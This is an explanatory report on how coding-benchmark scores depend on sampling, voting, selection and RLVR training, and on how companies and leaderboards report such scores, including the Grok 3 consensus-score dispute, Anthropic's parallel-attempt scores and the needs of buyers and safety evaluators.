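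One version of the target was the list of outputs from the program that won the vote. The other used the most common output for each input, so no single program might have produced the whole list.

| Target and samples per problem in training | Average sample | Vote | Oracle, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.8% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
| Winning program, 32 | 34.4% | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Separate outputs, 32 | 36.6% | 40.5% | 46.6% |
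| Winning program, 128 | 36.9% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| Separate outputs, 128 | 36.8% | 38.9% | 46.6% |

The best run raised the average by 6.1 points, more than half of the 10.4 points that voting had added before training. The higher score belongs to a new model with different parameters. But the training signal came from the old model's own programs, so the old model must have been fairly close to this level already, which supports the view that selection reveals ability the model already has.

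A separate experiment trained the model on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. The model's average on the unseen problems rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, so it may have learned something more general than the target outputs. But the gain is no larger than the standard error of either score, about three points.

The oracle score fell in all four runs, by 2.3 to 4.7 points, but each drop is only about one standard error. Those standard errors largely reflect the choice of problems, which was the same for every run, so the uncertainty in the differences may be smaller. Sharing the same problems also means the runs aren't independent confirmations of the drop.

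Launer and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to this training rewarding shared mistakes. Zuo and colleagues had earlier found larger gains from this kind of training in maths. There, a wrong majority answer does limited damage when most of the other wrong samples give different numbers, because those samples correctly earn no reward.

The two example problems show how the average can rise while the oracle score falls. Training on votes would push p from 60% towards 100% in the running example and from 35% towards zero on the shared-mistake problem, where eventually even a perfect judge would have no correct program to choose. The average over the two problems would rise from 47.5% to 50%, while pass@100 would fall from almost 100% to 50%.

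### Does reinforcement learning add anything that sampling can't find?

A larger dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each of the model's answers and training makes the correct ones more probable. Companies use this method to build reasoning models. Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or just makes them more consistent on problems they could already solve occasionally.

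One study compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k at large k. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, and tested it on 821 other problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was much better on a single try, but the original model solved more problems when each had 256 tries.

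Yue and colleagues report the same pattern for code. They list which problems two models could solve in a stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The model before RLVR solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Nineteen problems were on both lists, four were only on the first, and one was only on the second. (The starting model in this test had already learned to follow instructions, so it was not a raw base model.)

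They also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found that these answers resembled ones the original would readily write. This evidence is limited because the check used only two maths problems, with 16 answers from the trained model for each. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's, its scores improved slightly, but the gap at large k remained.

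They conclude that current RLVR makes correct answers more frequent but doesn't add new reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@k well above the original model's at every k they tested, presumably because the solutions added knowledge from outside the model.

If this conclusion is right, a model's pass@k before training indicates what the model could be trained to do routinely, which is a reason to think it measures something real. But it doesn't predict the score after training. In the table, pass@1 after 450 steps is still 40.8 points below the original pass@256, even though the training used correct answers.

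One reply is that pass@k at large k overweights rare successes. On a harder version of the probability questions, Dragoi and colleagues found that the original model led only when they counted problems with a success rate below about 1%, and it no longer led when they required a rate of 2.5%. Averaged over five kinds of maths question, the original model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, compared with 33.6% for the best trained model.

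These questions had few possible answers, so lucky guesses were likely. Dragoi and colleagues also mention a proposal by Wen and colleagues to count an answer only if the reasoning behind it is correct. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for 25 school maths problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also argue that guessing is not a serious problem for code, because a program has to pass every test. That is mostly true, except when the tests are weak or the output is only yes or no.

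The results are less uniform than the summary. Yue and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with six RLVR algorithms. Three of the six resulting models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the original model on the 821 competition problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set of maths problems. The clear losses in this experiment came with longer training.

Pass@256 also can't show whether a model has lost an ability or just succeeds less often. If the chance that a single sample is correct falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%, although the model can still produce a correct answer. A rise from 0.1% to 1% looks like a newly solved problem, so whether an ability is new or was already there is partly a matter of degree.

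*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains why training might lose rare successes. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and rewards those that score above the group's average. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 92% of the time, and the group gives no direct signal. Even after ten groups, there's a 45% chance that none of the answers was correct. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same parameters and can make the rare correct answer even rarer.

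Zhou's remedy starts by having the original model try each training problem eight times. If every answer is wrong, training holds the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of applying GRPO. Over three runs, this gave an average pass@1 of 29.0% and pass@256 of 73.0%, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 10.2% and 69.1% for the original model. If these results hold up, the loss of coverage comes from how people run RLVR and can be avoided.

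Zhou's scores for the original model and the first GRPO run match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal, even though the described training set-ups differ, so they shouldn't count as an independent replication. Zhou also reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 of the problems that the original model solved only rarely, but lists only 201 lost problems of all kinds. The second count should include the first, so the two are inconsistent unless they use different scales.

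*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order. In principle, this could help with the shortage of correct answers that Zhou describes, because practice on easier problems might raise p on harder ones until the model produces some correct answers to reward.

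Experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Zhou show that RLVR can raise pass@1 while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the runs that tracked pass@256 lasted no more than 1,000 steps. They don't establish whether much longer training, or training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns, has the same limit. Yue and colleagues suggest both as ways to overcome it.

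### Sharpening the distribution without training

If RLVR mainly makes already probable answers more probable, it may be possible to get some of the benefit by changing how we sample. Karan and Du proposed doing this with power sampling, which Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, develop further. If the model gives a whole program y the probability P(y), power sampling draws it with probability

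$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{P(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} P(y')^\alpha}$$

where α is greater than 1. This looks like lowering the temperature to 1/α, but temperature acts on one token at a time, while power sampling acts on finished programs.

The difference appears in the variant of the running example where token A has two possible endings. The two A programs have probabilities of 0.22 and 0.18, and both are wrong. Programs B and C, with 0.35 and 0.25, are right.

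| Program | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, either ending | 40% | 46% | 30% |
| B | 35% | 36% | 46% |
| C | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Chance of a right program | 60% | 54% | 70% |

Lowering the temperature favours A because its first token is the most probable, while power sampling favours B because B is the most probable finished program. Power sampling does not favour correct programs as such. If A had only one ending, both methods would give a correct program 54% of the time, because power sampling doesn't add B and C together the way a vote on behaviour does.

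Exact power sampling would require the probabilities of all possible programs, so every practical version is an approximation. Karan and Du's repeatedly proposes a changed text and accepts or rejects it according to its probability. A faster version, Power-SMC, grows many partial programs in parallel, and from time to time it copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. Ahmadi and colleagues found that this can discard partial programs that would have turned out right. Their version drops fewer of them and ends with a vote on behaviour, using inputs that the model wrote. They used 32 partial programs and α = 2. These are the HumanEval scores they report:

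| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, T = 1 | 20.7% | 28.0% | 63.4% |
| One sample, T = 0.5 | 30.5% | 7.9% | 55.5% |
| Karan and Du's method | 57.3% | 62.2% | 45.7% |
| Power-SMC | 58.5% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| Ahmadi and colleagues' method | 61.6% | 76.8% | 70.7% |

The scores for Karan and Du's method come from earlier papers, which used α = 4, so the comparison with the other rows isn't controlled.

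The two Qwen2.5 models made very large gains over one sample, without training or access to right answers. Voting accounted for little of this improvement. When Ahmadi and colleagues added a vote to Power-SMC and changed nothing else, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 73.2% to 76.2%. Most of the improvement came from using the model's own probabilities differently, which is strong evidence that the score from a single sample at T = 1 can greatly understate what a model's distribution contains.

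Poor baselines probably explain part of the gains. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 28.0% to 7.9% when the temperature dropped to 0.5. As with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's greedy score, a problem with the output format or with when to stop writing seems a more likely cause than poor knowledge of Python. A greedy baseline might have helped to settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

Qwen3-4B, which had a much better baseline, gained only seven or eight points from the two newer methods and lost 17.7 points with Karan and Du's. On AIME maths problems, it scored 18.9% with one ordinary sample, but 15.6% with either Power-SMC or Ahmadi and colleagues' method. Making a model's most probable answers more frequent helps only if those answers tend to be better than its typical ones, which apparently wasn't the case for Qwen3-4B on these problems.

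## How to read a reported coding score

A published score of 80% on a coding benchmark could be a greedy score, an average over samples, a score after selection or a pass@k. Readers can tell which only if the testers also publish how they got the score. This table lists the details to look for and how leaving each one out can mislead readers.

| Detail | How leaving it out can mislead |
|---|---|
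| Samples drawn per problem | A program chosen from 50 looks like the result of one try. |
| Answers submitted per problem | A system that keeps the best of several graded answers looks as if it had to commit to one. |
| Temperature and top-p | A setting that suits one model badly looks like a lack of ability. |
| Selection rule | The model gets credit for a choice that a different model made. |
| Information given to the selector | Hidden tests or worked examples make the selector look better than it would be on a new problem. |
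| Settings tuned on the test problems | The score includes some luck that won't carry over to other problems. |
| Cost | A small gain that took 50 times the computing looks free. |

The number of samples and the number of submissions can differ greatly. GenCluster, for example, used 5,000 programs per subtask and 50 submissions per problem.

A single sample from an agent can contain a lot of trial and error. In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script to reproduce a bug, edited the code and reran the script within 12 steps. Some other attempts took more than 100 turns. Each attempt counts as one sample, even though the model did some of the checking that an external selector would otherwise do.

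The prompt also affects the score. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues tested one Claude model with two system prompts that differed only in the agent's name. With five attempts per problem, the model scored 98.8% under one name and 79.3% under the other. The test had only ten problems, so the gap amounts to about two of them and may partly be chance.

### Conventions in research papers and model announcements

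Many papers still use the temperatures from the 2021 Codex experiments, 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Ivanova and colleagues, for example, average ten runs at 0.2. When a paper uses both temperatures, its pass@1 and pass@100 scores come from different sets of samples, so the gap between them reflects the change in temperature as well as the extra attempts.

Other papers report the score from a single greedy run, which needs no temperature, but the score can shift by a point or two if someone repeats the run on different hardware.

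Companies announcing models in 2026 mostly report scores averaged over a few attempts at a high effort setting. Digital Applied (2026) describes the usual method in Anthropic's June system card (the technical report that comes with a model) as maximum effort, default sampling and an average of five trials. "Default sampling" doesn't specify the temperature, but most users probably get the default settings too.

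A model's score can vary noticeably between trials. According to a page of notes titled *SWE-bench*, Claude Mythos Preview scored between 56.4% and 61.4% in five trials on a version of the benchmark that includes screenshots. The published average was 59.0%.

A score can also come from more than one model. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Digital Applied reports happened in 20.9% of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench. In a table from R&D World (2026), Fable scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released alongside it, scored 88.0%. The system card attributes the small gaps between the two to the safeguards, not to a difference in capability. Selection can also mix models. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports 65.4% for a system in which Anthropic's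 model did the main work and OpenAI's o1 combined the results.

Scores in an announcement's table may come from different procedures, because companies often copy their rivals' scores instead of rerunning the tests. On FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 49.1% for its own model at "Xhigh" effort and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The page refers readers to the system card for the rest of the method.

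Independent leaderboards follow different conventions. SWE-bench accepts everything from simple agents to systems that make several attempts and review them, and has a separate "Bash Only" comparison for comparing models. Epoch AI runs the models on its *SWE-bench Verified* page in the same simple loop unless otherwise noted. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard from Princeton, lists total cost, the number of runs and the range of scores across runs.

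### Tuning on the test problems

If testers try several settings on a benchmark and publish the best result, the score tends to be too high. Suppose a model has the same true score at five effort levels, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five will, on average, be about 2.3 points above the true score. With ten levels, the excess is about 3.1 points.

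OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Picking the highest of several scores tends to inflate the result when scores vary between runs. The page doesn't give that variation, so we can't calculate the inflation, but it must be small for scores near 100%. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic used the highest available effort unless noted. Fixing the setting in advance avoids this bias, though it can understate a model that does better with less effort. For example, a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 changes the model's best effort level on Vending-Bench from "max" to "high".

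Rerunning the best-scoring setting removes the luck of a single run, but the setting may still suit those problems unusually well. To avoid this, testers can choose temperatures, prompts and voting rules on one set of problems and report the score on another. For its FrontierCode score, OpenAI added a paragraph about writing clean code to the prompt. It published the text and said it had not optimised the prompt for the test.

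### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a score of 93.3% on the AIME 2025 maths contest using "cons@64", which means drawing 64 answers to each question and submitting the most common one.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee objected to people comparing Grok's consensus score with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort.

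| Model | One attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not given |

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was following OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix thought this was only partly true. OpenAI had published consensus scores for its older o1 model to show that o3-mini could beat it with a single attempt. Giving the older model this advantage made the new model's win more impressive, whereas xAI gave the advantage to the model it was promoting.

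The employee's objection was right about the ranking. With one attempt each, o3-mini led Grok 3 by 9.3 points. Without a consensus score for o3-mini, nobody could say which model would score higher if both had 64 attempts. Even the order of xAI's models depended on the procedure, since the mini version was ahead with one attempt and behind after voting.

xAI had published both kinds of score for AIME, so readers could at least check. Its coding result is harder to interpret. The announcement gives Grok 3 a score of 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, in the sentence after the AIME score, without stating whether it also used 64 samples. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news summary, describes the computing behind the reasoning models' results as large but unspecified. If xAI did use consensus for code, readers would also need to know how it decided that two programs agreed.

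### Anthropic's parallel attempts on SWE-bench

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gave two scores for each model on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% normally and 79.4% with what Anthropic called "high compute". Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%.

Anthropic got the higher scores by drawing several attempts in parallel and discarding any that broke the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work. An internal scoring model then picked one of the remaining attempts. The appendix that describes this method doesn't give the number of attempts.

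It does disclose that OpenAI's scores in the comparison covered only 477 of the 500 problems. Omitting 23 problems can change a score as much as a small gain from sampling. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model did on the other 23.

In Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), Nathan Lambert called the presentation of Anthropic's higher scores "arguably misleading" because users couldn't access the set-up behind them. But he also pointed out that Anthropic's method submits one answer without needing a perfect judge, so users would benefit if Anthropic offered it as a product.

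Lambert suggests three fair ways to compare models: by the scores users will get, by each model's peak score, or by publishing the computing used per question and comparing models that used similar amounts. Companies rarely publish enough information for the last two, so Lambert compares ordinary scores and ignores the higher bars on their charts.

By this standard, a company can fairly advertise a high-compute score if it sells the high-compute system. xAI did this in July 2025 with Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on one problem. Scientific American reported that Grok 4 scored 38.6% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and that Heavy scored 44.4%. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), subscribers could use Heavy for $300 a month.

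Anthropic kept the two-score format for its next major coding model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some extra detail in the footnotes. Meanwhile Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent, published a different pair of scores for the same model. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) lists them together:

| Tester | One attempt | With more attempts | How the extra attempts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77.2% | 82.0% | a scoring model chose one to submit |
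| Verdent | 76.1% | 81.2% | solved if any of three passed the hidden tests |

The gains are similar, 4.8 points for Anthropic and 5.1 for Verdent, but only Anthropic's system had to choose one answer from its attempts. Verdent's 81.2% is a pass@3 score, which counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Verdent also reported 82% with one attempt on a random subset of 100 problems, compared with 76.1% on the full 500. The settings differed slightly, but with only 100 problems, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

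### How much of a difference could be chance

On HumanEval+, Jiang and colleagues report 93.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with greedy decoding and 98.8% with voting at low thinking. The benchmark has 164 problems, so the model solved 154 with greedy decoding and 162 with voting, a difference of eight.

If we treat the problems as a random sample of all similar problems, the standard error of a score p on N problems is

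$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This gives 1.9 points for the greedy score and 0.9 for the vote. But both procedures were run on the same problems, so it's better to look only at the ones where their results differed. The vote failed on two problems, so greedy decoding solved at most two that the vote didn't.

| Solved only by greedy | Solved only by the vote | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|
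| 0 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 9 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.9% |

The last column is the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if each disagreement were a coin flip. Even in the worst case, it's below the usual 5% threshold. But the paper makes 18 comparisons, and we would expect about one in 20 to fall below that threshold even if there were no real differences. The greedy score also comes from a single run. So the eight problems are moderate evidence that voting helped this model, and much weaker evidence that it helps by five points.

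Scores also vary between runs on the same problems. In Ivanova and colleagues' tests on Python problems, Qwen3-235B averaged 74.0% in its reasoning mode, with a spread of 3.7 points across ten runs, and GPT-OSS 120B averaged 71.1%, with a spread of 2.1. If these spreads are standard deviations and the scores are normally distributed, GPT-OSS 120B would score higher in about a quarter of comparisons based on one run each. With ten runs each, that falls to about 2%, but more runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on too few problems.

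Some testers report margins of error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 5 a pass@1 of 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points. The next four models score between 40.8% and 45.3%, with similar margins. Fable 5 is clearly ahead, but the other four are too close together to rank with confidence.

The differences are smaller still near the top of a benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page, which the company has archived, lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 96.2%. The difference between first and third place is four problems out of 500.

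### Comparing models at equal cost

One way to compare a small model with a large one is to let the small model generate enough extra samples that both use the same amount of computing. *The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) compared code models of different sizes this way. The computing needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so generating five programs with a 13-billion-parameter model takes about as much computing as generating one with a 70-billion-parameter model.

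When the researchers used unit tests to choose among the programs, the smaller models did up to 15% better than the larger ones with the same compute. When they had no tests and ranked the programs another way, the small model's chosen program did worse than the large model's single one. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts from DeepSeek's model beat one from GPT-4o at a lower price, but only when the hidden tests were used to choose among the five. The result of a comparison at equal compute or price therefore depends on how the program is chosen, and a fair comparison includes the compute or money spent on choosing it.

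CodeMonkeys, a system from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, wrote ten candidate fixes for each SWE-bench issue, each with a test. It used the test results as votes to narrow the candidates to three, then picked one with a further selection procedure. All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified cost about $2,292, or $4.58 per problem. Writing the fixes accounted for 60% of the cost, writing the tests 19% and the final selection 6%. At least one candidate was correct for 69.8% of the problems, and the system submitted a correct one for 57.4%.

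That was in early 2025. By September 2026, Vals AI's page listed Claude Opus 5 at $1.29 per problem with a score of 97.0%. The newer model in a simple agent cost less and scored far higher than the older models with an elaborate selection procedure, so equal-cost results go out of date quickly.

Equal cost can also mean equal time, equal price or an equal number of samples. Samples can run in parallel, so ten may take little longer than one even if their price is ten times as high. Reasoning models write very different amounts before answering, so the same number of samples from two models may differ in price. Total price, as on the Princeton leaderboard, is easier to compare than a sample count, though it changes whenever a company changes its prices.

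### What buyers and safety evaluators need

Someone choosing a coding agent usually needs its average success rate on one attempt. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues argue that an engineer runs an agent once and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and picking the best result. A measure of repeated success such as Cover@τ is also useful for tasks that come up every day.

Verdent defends pass@3 as a measure for buyers because developers retry when something fails. This is reasonable when the failure is obvious, but a developer has no reason to retry when a fix looks right and fails only a hidden test. Buyers should also check that the score comes from a service like the one they will use. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found differences of up to 1.2% between providers running the same model.

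A safety evaluator has to account for attackers who can check every attempt. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack on 5% of its tries, a single test will miss the danger 95% of the time, but an attacker with 50 tries has a 92% chance of success. Pass@k describes a realistic use here, and a low single-attempt score could be falsely reassuring.

OpenAI published both kinds of score for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code.

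| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

Astra failed 12% of the time on one attempt, but it failed all four attempts on fewer than 1% of the tasks. Sol gained much less from four attempts than it would have if all the tasks were equally hard for it, in which case it would have solved 96% of them. Most of Sol's failures were on tasks it couldn't solve in four attempts.

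Repeated attempts are one part of elicitation. A weak prompt, missing tools or a low limit on reasoning can also hide what a model could do. In its elicitation guidelines, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, advises evaluators to look for spurious failures that a developer or attacker could easily fix, such as refusals or problems with the tool format. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's low greedy score on HumanEval+ may be the result of such failures.

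METR also compared repeated attempts at equal total time in *RE-Bench* (2024), which gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks and took the best result from several runs. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents, so a fair summary has to include both results.

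Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, lets evaluators run each problem several times and report the average, the most common result or pass@k. The evaluator has to decide which of these fits the threat being assessed.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation when they test their most capable models, to reduce the risk of underestimating them. They also commit to at least matching the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve. Evaluators can use this second commitment to choose k and the selector. An evaluator can reasonably use a perfect judge if an attacker could check every attempt, but pass@100 would overstate the danger if each failed attempt would alert the victim.

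A buyer also needs scores measured with the safeguards on, as in most of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 table, while an evaluator studying what the underlying model can do needs scores with them off, which is how OpenAI tested Astra on writing working exploits.

### Reading one score line by line

Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 82.0% with parallel attempts. Its method notes cover most of the questions in the table at the start of this section.

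**"77.2%, averaged over 10 trials"** is an average over samples, equivalent to solving 386 of the 500 problems. Averaging ten trials removes most of the run-to-run noise, but with only 500 problems, there is still a margin of error of up to about 3.7 points either way when generalising to similar problems. Some of the fixes counted as correct are probably wrong, because Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the fixes that had previously passed.

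**The full 500 problems.** Anthropic left none out, and the OpenAI scores it used for comparison also covered all 500 this time.

Anthropic reports a coding score with "no test-time compute" and a 200,000-token thinking budget. Test-time compute means computing spent while answering, which would normally include long reasoning. Here, "no test-time compute" seems to mean only that Anthropic didn't run parallel attempts.

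The model had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Anthropic added instructions to the prompt to use the tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first. A customer who doesn't add these instructions may get a different result. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the wording by trying it on these problems.

Sonnet scored 78.2% in a second configuration with a longer context window, which lets the model take in more text at once. That was equivalent to solving five more problems. Anthropic kept the lower score as its main result, rather than the higher one, because the longer window had been involved in recent technical faults.

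**Temperature and top-p.** The notes give a temperature of 1.0 for AIME but none for SWE-bench.

**The "82.0%" score** comes from several parallel attempts at each problem, from which the system chose one fix in the same way as for Claude 4. It is equivalent to solving 410 problems, 24 more than the average. Anthropic states that the selection used no hidden test information, so the score isn't a pass@k.

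**Number of attempts and cost.** The notes don't give the number of attempts or the cost, so we can't compare the 82.0% with another model's score at equal cost. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but we can't calculate the cost of a solved problem without the number of tokens or attempts. We also can't work out how many correct fixes the scoring model rejected, because Anthropic doesn't report how often at least one attempt was right.

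Anthropic uses the phrase "additional complexity" for the high-compute set-up as a whole. If the individual attempts also ran differently from those behind the 77.2% score, some of the 4.8-point gain may not come from selection. The average score of the attempts that the scoring model chose from would settle this, but the notes don't include it.
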